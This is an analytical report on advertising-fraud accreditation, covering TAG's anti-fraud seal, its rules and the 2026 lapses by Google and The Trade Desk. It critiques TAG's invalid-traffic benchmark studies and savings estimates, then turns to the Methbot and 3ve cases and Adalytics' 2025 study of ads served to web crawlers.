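The 2021 suspension shows that an industry-funded accreditation body can act against a company its members rely on, contrary to the simplest criticism of such bodies. But the circumstances favoured action, because undercounting cost the networks money and networks are among the council's members. The networks also had data they could check for the error and a trade association to pursue it.

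Advertisers, as buyers, had less to complain about than the sellers, since an undercount gave them viewers they had not paid for. They still had an interest in a count that both sides could trust. The votes are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the buyers supported the suspension or the sellers passed it without them.

Losses from invalid traffic fall differently, because the advertiser unknowingly pays for the bots that its vendor misses, while the website that showed the ads may earn money from the same error. An advertiser that cannot detect a 2 percent loss is unlikely to demand that the council suspend its vendor.

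The radio decisions suggest another explanation, that sanctions depend less on who loses money than on how easily auditors can identify a failure. Auditors can count the people in a panel and compare the number with a target, but they have no such target for sophisticated invalid traffic. Both explanations predict few sanctions for missing disguised bots. They differ on bots that identify themselves, because an auditor can check for those against a public list even if no advertiser has noticed the loss.

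## The TAG anti-fraud seal and the companies that let it lapse

Unlike the Media Rating Council, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) certifies whole companies. Its anti-fraud seal spread after large advertisers told their suppliers to get it. Google and The Trade Desk, which runs the largest independent ad-buying platform, let their seals lapse in 2026.

### Founders, members and dues

Three trade associations founded TAG in 2014: the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4A's) and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), which represents online media and advertising technology companies. According to PPC Land, anyone at the time could register a website, list ad space on it and collect money, and buyers had no dependable way to learn who was selling. TAG checks the background of each company that joins and lists those it approves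 in a public registry. Mike Zaneis has run TAG since 2015.

The industry also writes the rules. A working group from across the supply chain maintains the anti-fraud guidelines, and in 2024 a leadership council that includes Google helped revise the procedure for handling breaches. Companies pay for certification through their annual dues, which TAG does not publish. Check My Ads' *Trade Association & SSO Funding Relationships* (2026), a critical survey of the industry's governing bodies, says that such bodies also depend on sponsorship and other outside money.

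Even the number of TAG members is uncertain. TAG claimed more than 700 in 2022, and PPC Land found similar figures in late 2024. But TAG's *February 2026* (2026) newsletter put the number at 434, and Zaneis later said 500. The number of companies holding seals fell only slightly over the same period, so TAG may have changed how it counts members.

### What a company has to do

TAG opened its anti-fraud programme, Certified Against Fraud, in May 2016. *Ad Fraud and Transparency* (Zaneis and Chester, 2016) presented the programme's requirements as layers. A company had to register, appoint a compliance officer, follow the Media Rating Council's invalid-traffic standard, and filter out known fraudulent websites and data-centre addresses. Publishers had to disclose where they bought traffic, and a system of payment IDs was meant to show that money reached legitimate companies.

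Not every requirement applied to every company. According to AdExchanger's *TAG Goes Full Steam Ahead*, advertisers and agencies at first had to pass a background check, appoint the officer and remove non-human traffic from their counts, and publishers also had to do the filtering. TAG extended the filtering to buyers in 2018. In 2020 it dropped the rule on disclosing bought traffic, even though the ANA had identified such traffic as a common source of bots.

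The central rule in version 8 of the guidelines, which TAG (2022) released that July, requires a company to filter all its "monetizable transactions", such as impressions and clicks, for both general invalid traffic (GIVT) and sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). On paper, this is stricter than the Media Rating Council's rules, which make SIVT checks optional for most services. A company that cannot filter some of its transactions may request an exception in a letter from an executive that explains the scope and the reason.

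TAG does not test the filters itself. A company that builds its own filters must have an independent auditor certify that they meet a recognised standard, either the Media Rating Council's or a Chinese one. A company that buys filtering from a vendor must check that the vendor has that certification, so an ad agency can satisfy the rule by hiring an accredited verification vendor.

Many publishers found even that too expensive, and TAG now lets them rely on a selling platform that holds the seal. A recipe site, for example, can earn the seal because its selling platform has one, and the platform may have earned its own because its vendor passed a Media Rating Council audit. All three then have approval, but auditors have examined only the vendor's bot detection.

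All certified companies must also filter listed websites, apps and data-centre addresses. They may do this before or after the bid, so a platform can serve ads to bots in a data centre and keep its seal, provided it removes those impressions later. Other duties depend on what a company does, and several involve ads.txt, a public file in which a publisher names the companies allowed to sell its ad space.

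| Type of company | Further duties |
|---|---|
| Advertisers and agencies | Buy only from the sellers named in a publisher's ads.txt file, if it has one |
| Publishers | Publish an ads.txt file; since July 2026, support checks that the devices showing ads in certain apps are genuine |
| Buying and selling platforms | Honour ads.txt files and let others trace who gets paid; since July 2026, disclose details of any search or AI crawlers they run |
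| Verification vendors | None |

### Two routes to the same seal

A company can obtain the seal by self-attestation or by independent validation. To self-attest, the company describes in detail how it meets the rules, and its compliance officer and a business executive sign binding statements that it does. TAG's staff review the documents and may ask for more. Independent validation requires similar statements and a report from an outside auditor. TAG awards the same seal in either case and records in its registry which route the company used.

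Since 2019 TAG has required an outside audit of any company that wants its seal to cover a European country, all of Europe or the world. It extended the requirement to China in 2021. A company that wants the seal only for the United States can attest to its own compliance, but it still needs an auditor's approval for any bot filter it built.

As of 2026, outside auditors had checked 74 percent of the seals in TAG's four programmes, which cover fraud, malicious ads, brand safety and transparency. Companies vouched for the other 80 or so seals themselves. Geography probably explains much of the audited share, because 80 percent of the seals covered more than one market and any seal that included Europe required an audit. The audited share may be different for the anti-fraud seal alone.

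These audits are lighter than the Media Rating Council's. TAG says they provide "limited assurance", an accounting term for a review with less testing than a full audit. The auditor looks at things like the compliance officer's job description, staff training, written procedures and the company's own quarterly tests. ABC UK, one of the audit firms, explains the rules to the company and recommends improvements before the audit, which it usually conducts by video call. It then sends a private report to the company and TAG. The company can pick any audit firm that specialises in digital media, whereas the Media Rating Council selects the accountants itself.

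The seal covers a legal entity within a stated market. All of the company's significant ad business in that market has to comply, so a platform cannot certify a well-run video exchange and leave out a display exchange full of bot traffic. But an advertiser learns little from the seal about the particular exchange it is buying from, because nobody has reported on that exchange separately. The Media Rating Council's accreditation gives precise information about one product, but a company can keep its worst products out of the audit.

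### How advertisers created the demand

No law requires the seal. Much of the demand for it came from Procter & Gamble (P&G), the consumer-goods company. In 2017 its chief brand officer, Marc Pritchard, said P&G would buy media only from certified companies because it did not want to waste money on "a crappy media supply chain". P&G wrote the requirement into its contracts with suppliers. By April 2017 more than 200 companies from over twenty countries had registered with TAG, the step before applying for a seal.

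One advertiser could have this much influence because a selling platform cannot become certified for P&G's campaigns alone. Once it has met the rules to keep one large customer, all its other customers benefit at no cost. Those customers then have little reason to demand certification themselves, so the arrangement depends heavily on the few advertisers that do.

Industry bodies give TAG's seals some support. The British branch of the IAB ties part of its own certificate to them, and the ANA still recommends TAG certification as best practice. But neither body can withhold an advertising budget from a platform that isn't certified.

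### The withdrawals of 2026

Participation peaked in 2025, when TAG awarded 326 seals to 207 companies. In March 2026 it announced 307 seals for 196 companies, the first net decline since 2018 (TAG, 2026). These totals combine all four programmes. TAG reports that 157 companies held the anti-fraud seal and 133 held the brand-safety seal at the end of 2024. According to *Old locks, new thieves. It's time to retire the verification rubber stamp* (Dhalluin, 2026), brand-safety seals reached a record in 2026 while anti-fraud seals declined. If so, the anti-fraud programme lost a larger share of its participants than the totals suggest.

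In June, Adweek's *TAG Loses Ground as P&G Drops Mandate* (2026) explained part of the decline. Google had held three of the four seals and The Trade Desk all four. Both companies had let their seals lapse and did not plan to renew them. TAG's March list had already omitted both. Their seven seals would account for more than a third of that year's drop of nineteen.

Google said it had reviewed its outside certifications and chosen to keep its Media Rating Council (MRC) accreditations, which overlapped substantially with the TAG seal. Zaneis told Adweek that Google was "absolutely correct" and that audits by the accounting firm EY for the MRC had found substantial overlap. He also mentioned the staff that each certification programme requires. Google remains a dues-paying member of TAG and, according to Dhalluin, keeps its seat on the leadership council, where it can help oversee the seal.

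The Trade Desk declined to comment. PPC Land's *Publicis and The Trade Desk make up* (2026) reports that the company had concluded its internal controls were already stricter than some of TAG's requirements. That may be true, but an advertiser cannot confirm it without an outside check like the one The Trade Desk had just given up.

P&G told Adweek that it now "encourages" suppliers to hold the anti-fraud seal but no longer requires it by contract. TAG's website still quotes Pritchard's promise. The trade press accounts of Adweek's report do not give the date of P&G's policy change, so it is unclear whether Google and The Trade Desk knew of it when they decided not to renew.

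Other companies criticized the certifications more bluntly, but anonymously. The head of one that sells ad space called them "a farce", according to PPC Land's *Ad tech's trust layer fractures*. An executive on the buying side said his company had dropped them years earlier because ads.txt and similar free files already showed who was allowed to sell which ad space. His argument applies to TAG's registry of legitimate companies but not to its filtering rules, since a properly listed seller can still have bots on its pages. In AdExchanger's *Publisher Problems, DSP Solutions; Who's Tagging Out?*, a seller predicted that more companies would consider leaving now that major buyers seemed indifferent.

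Zaneis described the departures as normal turnover, which he put at 5 to 10 percent a year for a trade organisation. That range isn't directly comparable with the fall of about 5 percent in certified companies, because it counts only members who leave, while the fall is net of new companies. In earlier years enough companies joined TAG to replace those that left, but in 2026 too few did.

### An empty formality?

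Critics argue that companies left because the seal had stopped meaning anything. Dhalluin, who makes the most detailed case, reports that TAG upheld one of the 43 complaints of non-compliance it received over four years, and that under its current rules only TAG's staff can decide to open an investigation. He also objects that TAG certifies procedures and does not measure how many bots get through. He recommends that advertisers replace certificates with continuous measurement, and he stands to gain if they do, because he founded a company that sells ad-fraud analytics.

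Many of the 43 complaints may have been unfounded, so the figures are weak evidence on their own. Still, they suggest that a certified company has little reason to fear losing its seal after a complaint. TAG can bar a company from certification for between six months and five years, but it discloses little in its public summaries about how often it does so. In its account of 2025, the only result TAG lists under the heading for non-compliance is a briefing on how to recognise and report child sexual abuse material, which it arranged after allegations that the industry had profited from ads beside such material.

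TAG has also struggled to control the use of its seals. Adweek found that the video site Dailymotion still displayed them after its certifications had disappeared from the registry, and Dhalluin describes another company that did the same for two years. He also criticizes TAG over a third company, which disappeared from the registry after it paid for renewal but fell behind on its audit. That case is better evidence that TAG upheld its standards, since payment alone did not keep the company certified.

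TAG's rules had substance. In January 2018, TAG made ads.txt compulsory for publishers, giving the IAB Tech Lab's specification its first means of enforcement. An agency that had bought ads without screening for sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) would have had to start filtering it. TAG's own studies also report less invalid traffic when several certified companies handle an ad, though those figures need scrutiny.

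### Or no buyer to insist?

Google and The Trade Desk may instead have left because they could do so without losing business. This explanation fits the timing better than Google's stated reason. The overlap with the Media Rating Council is as old as the seal. In Cablefax's launch interview, *TAG Launches Anti-Fraud Certification Program*, Zaneis described compliance with the council's rules as the baseline for every participant. Google kept its seals for years despite that duplication. In January 2026, eleven days before the renewal deadline, the council confirmed in writing that Google's compliance with its invalid-traffic standard satisfied two of TAG's requirements, which should have made renewal easier.

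The two programmes also overlapped only partly. Accreditation of named metrics on YouTube does not show that Google filters every transaction in its ad business, as TAG's rule requires. The council's measurement audits also do not show that a buying platform complies with ads.txt files. Zaneis conceded more than he needed to when he agreed with Google, because his reasoning would excuse many other accredited companies from TAG's programme.

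Several of those companies stayed in the program, including HUMAN and Pixalate, whose bot detection the council accredits and which appear on TAG's list for 2026. DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science are among the 32 companies that earned at least three seals (PPC Land, 2026). Verification vendors need advertisers and other certified companies to trust them, so they could lose customers if they lacked a seal. Advertisers can choose another verification vendor, but they have to use Google to reach people on YouTube or through Google search.

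Market power does not fully explain the lapses. Amazon and Microsoft, both larger than The Trade Desk, also earned at least three seals in 2026. The Trade Desk was trying to rebuild investors' confidence after a difficult 2025 and would probably have kept any credential that reassured customers. Dropping all four seals suggests that it thought few customers would care.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Advertisers may have stopped insisting on the seal because nearly every large supplier had one and it no longer helped them choose. Suppliers would then have had less reason to take it seriously. On the available evidence, weak demand explains the 2026 withdrawals better than a sudden discovery that the seal was worthless. Google kept its more expensive accreditation from the Media Rating Council, which PPC Land points out that drug advertisers, for example, require, while they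 do not require TAG's. Stronger evidence would come from a large advertiser requiring the seal again, or from data on whether invalid traffic on Google's platforms changed after the seals lapsed.

The departures also affect TAG's statistics. TAG counts a route from advertiser to publisher as a certified channel if at least three companies along it hold the anti-fraud seal. Suppose a certified agency uses The Trade Desk to buy ad space through a certified selling platform, and the publisher has no seal. That route had three certified companies in 2025 but has two in 2026, because The Trade Desk no longer counts. Its traffic therefore moves into the uncertified group, even if all four companies filter bots as they did before.

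## Did invalid traffic fall where companies were certified?

To support its claim that its anti-fraud seal works, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) relies mainly on studies it has commissioned since 2017 from The 614 Group, an advertising consultancy. Each found little invalid traffic in certified channels. The size of the reduction depends on the baseline, and TAG has used baselines from 1.19 to about 12 percent.

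### The benchmark studies

For the first study, which TAG (2017) published that December, the ad agencies GroupM, IPG Mediabrands and Horizon Media supplied records of campaigns that ran from July to October. Three verification vendors, DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and Moat, had already classified the impressions and marked 97 million out of 6.55 billion, or 1.48 percent, as invalid. The 614 Group did not audit the data.

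For an industry average, the consultants blended rates published by DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and White Ops, a bot-detection company now called HUMAN. The blended rate was 8.83 percent for display ads in North America and 12.03 percent with video included. TAG's headline figure, an 83 percent reduction, is based on the lower rate. The higher rate would have given an 88 percent reduction, but nearly all the impressions in the study were display ads, so the lower rate was the fairer choice.

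The two rates being compared may have counted different kinds of invalid traffic. According to the 2017 study, the vendors' published rates covered only general invalid traffic (GIVT), while the rate for certified channels also included sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). If so, the study understated the reduction. But when TAG (2018) announced the next study, it said The 614 Group had expanded the analysis to include SIVT, and a table in TAG's 2023 report lists the 2017 study as covering GIVT only. TAG has therefore given incompatible descriptions of the 2017 rate for certified channels.

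The 2018 study covered 75 billion impressions, including ads in mobile apps, and TAG put the reduction in invalid traffic at 84 percent. AdExchanger's *TAG Claims That A Clean Supply Chain Reduces Fraud By 84%* reports that five agencies supplied the data and that only 109 companies held the seal. For 2019, PPC Land's *Invalid traffic (IVT) rates in TAG Certified channels fall to 1.41%* (2019) reports 201 billion impressions from six agencies and a rate 88 percent below a blend of vendors' figures. The American rate was 1.05 percent in 2020 and has stayed below 1 percent since, most recently in a study of 745 billion impressions by TAG (2024).

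TAG also commissioned European studies, beginning with traffic from 2018. Later studies on both continents compared certified channels with "non-certified" ones in the same agencies' data. This is a better method because the same vendors classify both groups.

| Study | Impressions in certified channels | Invalid | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2017 | 6.55 billion | 1.48% | Vendors' published rates | 83% |
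| US 2018 | 75 billion | 1.68% | Industry average | 84% |
| Europe, 2018 traffic | 4 billion | 0.53% | Vendors' rates (8.99%) | 94% |
| US 2019 | 201 billion | 1.41% | Vendors' rates | 88% |
| US 2023 | 648 billion | 0.82% | Non-certified channels (1.19%) | 31% |
| Europe 2024 | 308 billion | Under 1% | Non-certified channels | 62% |

With the better comparison, the reduction is much smaller. It drops from 88 percent to 31 percent in the United States and from 94 percent to 62 percent in Europe. The 31 percent reduction is equivalent to the 45.8 percent higher rate in non-certified channels that TAG (2023) reported. TAG's *Fourth European Fraud Study Shows 3x More Fraud in Non-Certified Channels* (2022) had already found a similar gap, with 0.55 percent invalid traffic in certified channels and three times as much in the others.

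### What "non-certified" means

In these studies, a non-certified channel has at least one certified company. TAG gives the example of a channel in which the agency is certified but the buying platform, selling platform and publisher are not. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding certified companies to a channel that already has one. It may understate the effect of the whole programme, because the first certified company may filter out much of the invalid traffic. None of the benchmark studies reports a rate for channels with no certified company.

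TAG's estimates of money saved depend on that missing rate. In 2017 its chief executive, Mike Zaneis, said it was "a little early" to convert the remaining invalid traffic into dollars (Marketing Dive, 2017). TAG's *US Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2024) later estimated the industry's savings. American advertisers spent $118.2 billion on display and video ads in 2023. TAG assumed that 9.96 percent of this, or $11.78 billion, would have gone to invalid traffic without anti-fraud programmes. It estimated that at least 90 percent of the spending, $106.4 billion, passed through at least one certified company. At the measured average of 0.92 percent, the loss on that part was $979 million. TAG subtracted this from the $11.78 billion to get a saving of $10.8 billion, or 92 percent of the assumed loss.

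The subtraction is wrong because the first loss covers all the spending and the second covers only 90 percent of it. This treats the remaining $11.8 billion as if none of it were lost. At TAG's own rate of 9.96 percent, about $1.2 billion of that would have been lost, which reduces the saving to $9.6 billion.

TAG's *European Ad Fraud Savings Report* (2025) avoids this error. It applies an assumed rate of 10.36 percent to €48.3 billion of spending, which gives a potential loss of €5 billion. It then subtracts an estimated €368 million lost in "protected" channels and €1.19 billion lost in the rest, which leaves a saving of €3.45 billion, or 69 percent. TAG (2026) still cited that figure as a highlight of its annual impact report in February 2026.

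When TAG estimates savings, it counts traffic in both certified and non-certified channels as "protected." This includes traffic that TAG counts as non-certified when it promotes the seal.

### Recomputing the savings

The assumed rates of about 10 percent come from DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science, Moat and Pixalate, which measured traffic near publishers and selling platforms, before most of the filtering. The rates of about 1 percent come from agencies at the other end of the chain, after up to three or four companies had filtered the traffic. TAG acknowledges this difference, writing that "where you measure matters".

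The gap between the two points reflects all the filtering between them, some of which would happen without any seal. Real-time filtering and lists of approved sites were already industry tactics, according to the 2017 study, and agencies interviewed for it said they stopped buying from publishers with too much invalid traffic. A selling platform can therefore have a commercial reason to remove bots even if nobody certifies it.

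The benchmark studies allow a different calculation. If certified channels in Europe had 62 percent less invalid traffic than non-certified ones, their rate was 38 percent of the non-certified rate. Since the certified rate was below 1 percent, the non-certified rate was below 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6 percent. For the United States, TAG published the non-certified rate directly. The savings on protected spending are then:

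| Assumed rate without the seal | US saving | European saving |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered traffic (9.96% and 10.36%) | $9.6 billion | €3.45 billion |
| Non-certified channels (1.19% and at most 2.6%) | $0.3 billion | At most €0.6 billion |

Each extra percentage point in the baseline adds about $1.1 billion to the American saving and €370 million to the European one. The savings figures therefore depend far more on the choice of baseline than on anything TAG measured.

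The lower baseline is probably too low, because non-certified channels already benefit from some certified companies. A selling platform that filters bots to earn the seal also filters them for customers whose other suppliers have no seal. TAG's higher baseline has some historical support. A 2015 study by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) and the accounting firm Ernst & Young estimated American losses to invalid traffic in the previous year at $4.6 billion, roughly 9 percent of online ad revenue at the time. MarTech Series' *European Fraud Study* (2023) also fits the higher baseline, reporting a rate of 8.85 percent for connected television ads in non-certified channels, against 1.28 percent in certified ones.

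But a rate from 2014 or from one medium does not show what would have happened across the whole market in 2023, after nearly a decade of improvements in detection. Based on these studies, the American saving could be anywhere from $0.3 billion to $9.6 billion, and only the lower figure rests on a comparison within a single set of data.

TAG's estimate of protected spending is also rough. In Europe, TAG counted the €23.2 billion of social media ad spending as protected because nearly all the major platforms held the seal. It added €13.6 billion because Google was certified and 54 percent of publishers in a survey used Google's ad server. This assumes that those publishers received the same share of ad spending. Google has since let its seal lapse. If no other certified company handled that €13.6 billion, the estimated annual saving would now be nearly €1.3 billion lower under the same method,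 even if Google's filters had not changed.

### The same vendors before and after

The vendors that classify impressions for the studies also sell filters to the companies under study. This can make certification look more effective than it is, even if every vendor reports its results accurately.

Suppose a selling platform receives a million ad requests, of which 100,000 come from bots, and a vendor can recognise 60,000 of those bots. If the platform buys the vendor's pre-bid filter, it blocks those 60,000 and is left with 940,000 requests, including 40,000 from bots the vendor cannot recognise. When the agency hires the same vendor to measure the delivered ads, the vendor reports no invalid traffic, although the true rate is 4.3 percent. Without the filter, the vendor would report 6 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. The filter therefore appears to eliminate invalid traffic when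 it actually reduces the rate by 57 percent.

Real campaigns are more complicated, because vendors learn more after an ad is delivered and agencies may use a different vendor from the platform. But vendors that share lists and methods will tend to miss the same bots. The studies count every impression from an undetected bot as valid, so a bot operator who learns to evade DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science lowers the reported rate of invalid traffic.

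Commercial pressure may also keep the rates low. Most agency executives interviewed for the 2023 study said their contracts now included the 1 percent benchmark. "Our clients expect us to beat the standard, and we largely do," one told the consultants. An agency with such a contract has little reason to hire a vendor that finds more bots. The studies do not show that any agency chose its vendor this way, but their design would not have revealed it if one had.

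### Careful buyers and selected data

Certified channels may also have less invalid traffic because careful advertisers prefer them. TAG describes this preference as part of its success. In TAG's *European Ad Fraud Study Shows 62% IVT Reduction* (2024), Zaneis says buyers "are increasingly shifting their investments to those channels". The summary of TAG's *2024 European Fraud Benchmark Study* (2024) describes a "flywheel" that begins when buyers request certified partners and plan their campaigns around ad space with little invalid traffic. Such buyers probably also avoid suspicious websites and would have low rates of invalid traffic even without the seal.

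Invalid traffic can vary greatly between websites, even within one certified company's network. Lunio, a company that sells protection against invalid clicks, found an average invalid rate of 12.02 percent across the websites in Google's display network, at a time when Google held the anti-fraud seal. The rate was 0.76 percent on the *New York Times* site and above 60 percent on the worst site Lunio named. An advertiser who bought the cheapest space might have seen many more bots than one who bought only from established newspapers.

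The mix of devices could have a similar effect. In the American certified channels in 2023, 1.55 percent of desktop impressions were invalid, against 0.46 percent on phones and televisions combined. About a third of the certified impressions were on desktops. If two-thirds of the non-certified impressions were on desktops, that difference alone would produce the overall rate of 1.19 percent, even if certification had no benefit. The 2023 report does not give the mix for non-certified channels. The consultants had the data to compare channels within each device type, which would have settled the matter.

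The agencies also decide what to share, so the data are not necessarily representative of everything they bought, let alone of advertisers who do not use large agencies. TAG stresses that the studies include all the impressions the consultants received, without sampling, but this does not correct for what the agencies may have left out. The growth from 6.55 billion impressions to 745 billion, which TAG presents as evidence of wider adoption, also reflects the addition of agencies, mobile ads and connected television.

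There is some evidence that the agencies' systems let through even obvious bots. Adalytics found bots that identify themselves being served ads bought by GroupM, IPG, Omnicom, Publicis and Horizon, all of which have supplied data for TAG's studies.

### The advertisers' own studies

The Association of National Advertisers (ANA) and White Ops published four "bot baseline" studies between 2014 and 2019. White Ops placed detection code in the campaigns of ANA members who volunteered and projected the results to the whole market. The estimated annual worldwide losses to bots were $6.3 billion for 2015, $7.2 billion for 2016, $6.5 billion for 2017 and $5.8 billion for 2019.

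The decline after 2016 is better evidence of a real fall than TAG's series, because online ad spending was growing and the same company measured throughout. It is still weak evidence that certification reduced fraud. The ANA helped found TAG, White Ops sold bot detection, and members who volunteer for a fraud study are likely to be more careful than most. The studies also tracked the market as a whole, so they cannot separate the effect of the seal from the effects of better filters, ads.txt files or police action.

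The ANA now publishes a quarterly benchmark of programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of ad space. It tracks the share of spending that goes to measurable, viewable impressions free of invalid traffic, on sites that do not exist mainly to show ads. ANA (2026) put that share at 45.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, with only 0.1 percent going to invalid traffic. Much more went to fees and ads that nobody could see.

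That 0.1 percent is a tenth of the benchmark agencies put in their contracts, but it covers only participating advertisers and the traffic their vendors could measure. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) found a gap of 13.3 percentage points between better- and worse-performing advertisers in the share of ads that could not be measured. Vendors cannot report bots among those unmeasured ads. The ANA benchmark is also not independent of the accreditor, because TAG runs it jointly with the ANA and Fiducia, a data company.

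A related analysis shows that low-quality pages can have a low rate of invalid traffic. TAG and its partners looked for "AI slop", low-quality pages that publishers mass-produce with generative AI. TAG (2026) reported that only 0.05 percent of the traffic on these pages was invalid, compared with 0.32 percent on clean pages, and that advertisers paid more for the slop pages, $7.08 per thousand qualifying impressions compared with $6.15. The invalid-traffic rate cannot be used to determine whether real people visited the slop pages or the pages' operators bought traffic good enough to pass as real.

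### What other vendors report

Companies that sell fraud protection usually publish much higher rates.

| Producer | Invalid traffic | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Integral Ad Science | 0.92–1.40% | Ads in 2025, by the advertiser's industry |
| Spider Labs | 5.58% | Ad traffic in the first half of 2026 |
| Lunio | 8.51% | 2.7 billion clicks, August 2024 to July 2025 |
| Pixalate | 9–29% | From websites in Ukraine to connected television in France, late 2024 |
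| Fraudlogix | 20.64% | 105.7 billion impressions worldwide |

The figures come from PPC Land's *Advertisers face 4 times higher MFA rate on mobile web display*, Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026), Lunio's report, Pixalate (2025) and Fraudlogix's *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026). All five companies sell detection or protection.

Two of the five, Integral Ad Science and Pixalate, also contributed to TAG's unfiltered average of about 10 percent. Their published rates differ by a factor of at least six. The rates could be consistent, since Integral Ad Science may be reporting on campaigns that already use filters, but an average of such different rates depends heavily on each vendor's weight. For example, three vendors at 2 percent and one at 35 percent would average just over 10 percent. TAG's account of its method includes only the combined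 figure.

Lunio's figure is not directly comparable with TAG's because it counts clicks instead of impressions and includes accidental clicks. It also comes only from accounts with Lunio's protection switched off, although the ad platforms' own filters were still running. Lunio multiplies its rate by $740 billion of worldwide online ad spending to estimate losses of $63 billion. That assumes its customers' clicks represent all online advertising, including the many ads sold by the impression.

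The IAB's *Faulty Fraud* criticises such extrapolations. It explains that some vendors judge whole websites, so a few bots on a legitimate site can lead them to label many normal impressions as fraudulent. Multiplying the inflated rate by average ad prices adds a second error, because fraudulent ad space is usually cheaper than average. The IAB represents companies that sell ads, so it has an interest in low estimates. But its second objection also applies to the savings reports of TAG, which the IAB helped found. TAG multiplied its 10 percent rate by total spending, which assumes that bot traffic, if not filtered out, would have sold at the same price as other traffic.

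Other figures count fraud schemes instead of measuring a rate. DoubleVerify reported that schemes on connected television rose by 140 percent in the year to early 2026, according to OECD's *AI-Driven CTV Ad Fraud Surges 140% Globally, Causing Financial Harm to Advertisers* (2026). A vendor can find more schemes because there are more of them, because it is looking harder or because operators split one large scheme into several small ones. Forecasts are also uncertain. Dhalluin (2026), in *Is adtech broken?*, puts South Africa's possible losses over the next year at between R2.8 billion and R12 billion.

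### Methbot and 3ve

Police action could also explain any fall in invalid traffic. In November 2018 the US Justice Department charged eight men over two large bot operations, Methbot and 3ve.

According to the prosecutors, the Methbot group rented more than 1,900 servers in data centres and used them to load ads on counterfeit versions of more than 5,000 websites. To evade the industry's lists of data-centre addresses, it leased over 650,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers looked like home computers. The operators of 3ve instead infected more than 1.7 million real home computers with malware that loaded ads in hidden browsers. Aleksandr Zhukov, who led the Methbot group, was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2021.

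The dates make it hard to credit the seal alone for the decline. White Ops exposed Methbot in December 2016 and published its addresses so that platforms could block them. TAG's first benchmark study began seven months later, so the series has no baseline from before Methbot collapsed. The authorities shut down 3ve in autumn 2018, around the time TAG released that year's study. In the next study, the American rate fell from 1.68 to 1.41 percent.

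The shutdowns probably had a limited direct effect, because the sums involved were small. Prosecutors said advertisers paid more than $7 million for Methbot's fake views and more than $29 million for 3ve's. The combined total is well under 1 percent of the ANA's estimate for a single year, even though the schemes ran for about four years. The arrests may have deterred other operators, but none of the studies measured deterrence. Removing a botnet lowers the reported rate only if vendors had been detecting its traffic.

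The case also provides a rare check on a vendor's estimate. White Ops had said that Methbot was earning $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, the group would have needed at most three days to collect the $7 million that prosecutors attributed to more than two years of activity. Prosecutors usually charge what they can prove, so their figure may be too low. Even so, the difference is a reason to treat detection companies' industry-wide estimates with caution.

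### What probably fell

The best evidence for a reduction comes from desktop ads, which TAG's studies have covered from the start. The 2017 rate was 1.48 percent. In 2023, certified desktop ads had a total invalid rate of 1.55 percent, including about 0.5 points of general invalid traffic. If the 2017 figure counted only general invalid traffic, as TAG's later documents indicate, general invalid traffic fell by about two-thirds in six years. If it counted both kinds, as the original study states, invalid traffic on desktops did not fall, and the overall rate dropped below 1 percent largely because the studies added phones and televisions.

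The first reading is somewhat more likely, because two later TAG documents support it and the seal requires companies to filter traffic using shared lists. Certified channels also had a lower rate of invalid traffic than non-certified channels whenever TAG published a comparison. Certified companies therefore probably let through less of the easily detected invalid traffic. How much of this is due to the seal is unknown, because TAG has published no comparable series for companies that never sought it.

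There is no sound estimate of how common sophisticated bots are or whether they are becoming more common. The 0.59 percent that vendors found in certified channels in 2023 includes only what they recognised, and it could rise because bots became more common or because detection improved. A better study would follow individual platforms before and after they gained or dropped the seal. It would hire a vendor that does not filter for those platforms, and add its own bots to measure the share that vendor misses.

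## The 2025 test with openly declared bots

On 28 March 2025 Adalytics published a study that started from visits known to have come from bots and looked at which ads those bots received. This avoided the main weakness of the benchmark studies, which relied on vendors to report how many bots they had recognised. One of the bots identified itself in a way that any platform could check against a public list. The Media Rating Council (MRC) and DoubleVerify published rebuttals, and DoubleVerify then sued Adalytics.

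### Three crawlers

The bots were web crawlers, programs that load pages and record what they find. Adalytics obtained records from three of them, which together covered more than two million websites and more than seven years. None of the operators was trying to earn ad money.

HTTP Archive, a project that studies how websites are built, loads millions of pages a month from Google's data centres. Its user agent contains "PTST", which has been on the industry's shared bot list since 2013. A platform could therefore recognise the bot by its user agent or its IP address. HTTP Archive's records are public, so anyone can repeat that part of the study.

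URLScan is a security service that visits suspicious web addresses submitted by users, takes a screenshot of each page and logs everything that loads. It usually identifies itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. It often works from data centres but sometimes appears to use home internet addresses. Its records are searchable.

The third crawler belongs to a company that shared its data on condition of anonymity. It visits about seven million websites a month, poses as an ordinary browser and occasionally uses home IP addresses too.

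Of the three crawlers, only HTTP Archive consistently declares itself as a bot. Adalytics called its study the "largest analysis of declared bot traffic" in digital advertising, so a reader could easily miss that the other two were disguised. A vendor needs only a list of known bots to catch HTTP Archive, but may need the methods for sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) to catch the others.

### How Adalytics traced the ads

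A crawler's log includes the web addresses that each part of a page loaded from or reported to. Adalytics used these addresses to identify the platforms that had bought and sold each ad. For some ads bought through The Trade Desk, the win notice also carried encoded text, which decoded to labels such as "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance". Adalytics treated such a label as a sign that the advertiser might be paying for DoubleVerify's bot filter.

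One of these ads was a US Navy recruiting ad that URLScan received on msn.com in June 2023. The Trade Desk had bought the space through Index Exchange, a selling platform. Index Exchange had said publicly that HUMAN protected all of the exchange's ad space before any request reached a buyer.

Adalytics also tested a tool that Integral Ad Science sells to publishers. The tool runs on a publisher's page and returns "true" if a visitor is invalid traffic and "false" if the visitor is valid. The crawlers' logs recorded these results, so Adalytics could count how often the tool mistook a known bot for a person.

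### Ads for the Navy, ads for The Trade Desk

Ads for thousands of brands had reached the crawlers since at least 2020. The advertisers included Pfizer, several US government agencies, and Procter & Gamble, whose contracts had made TAG's anti-fraud seal important. The Trade Desk's ads for its own services also reached bots. Many of the platforms that handled these ads had announced they used HUMAN's technology to keep bots out.

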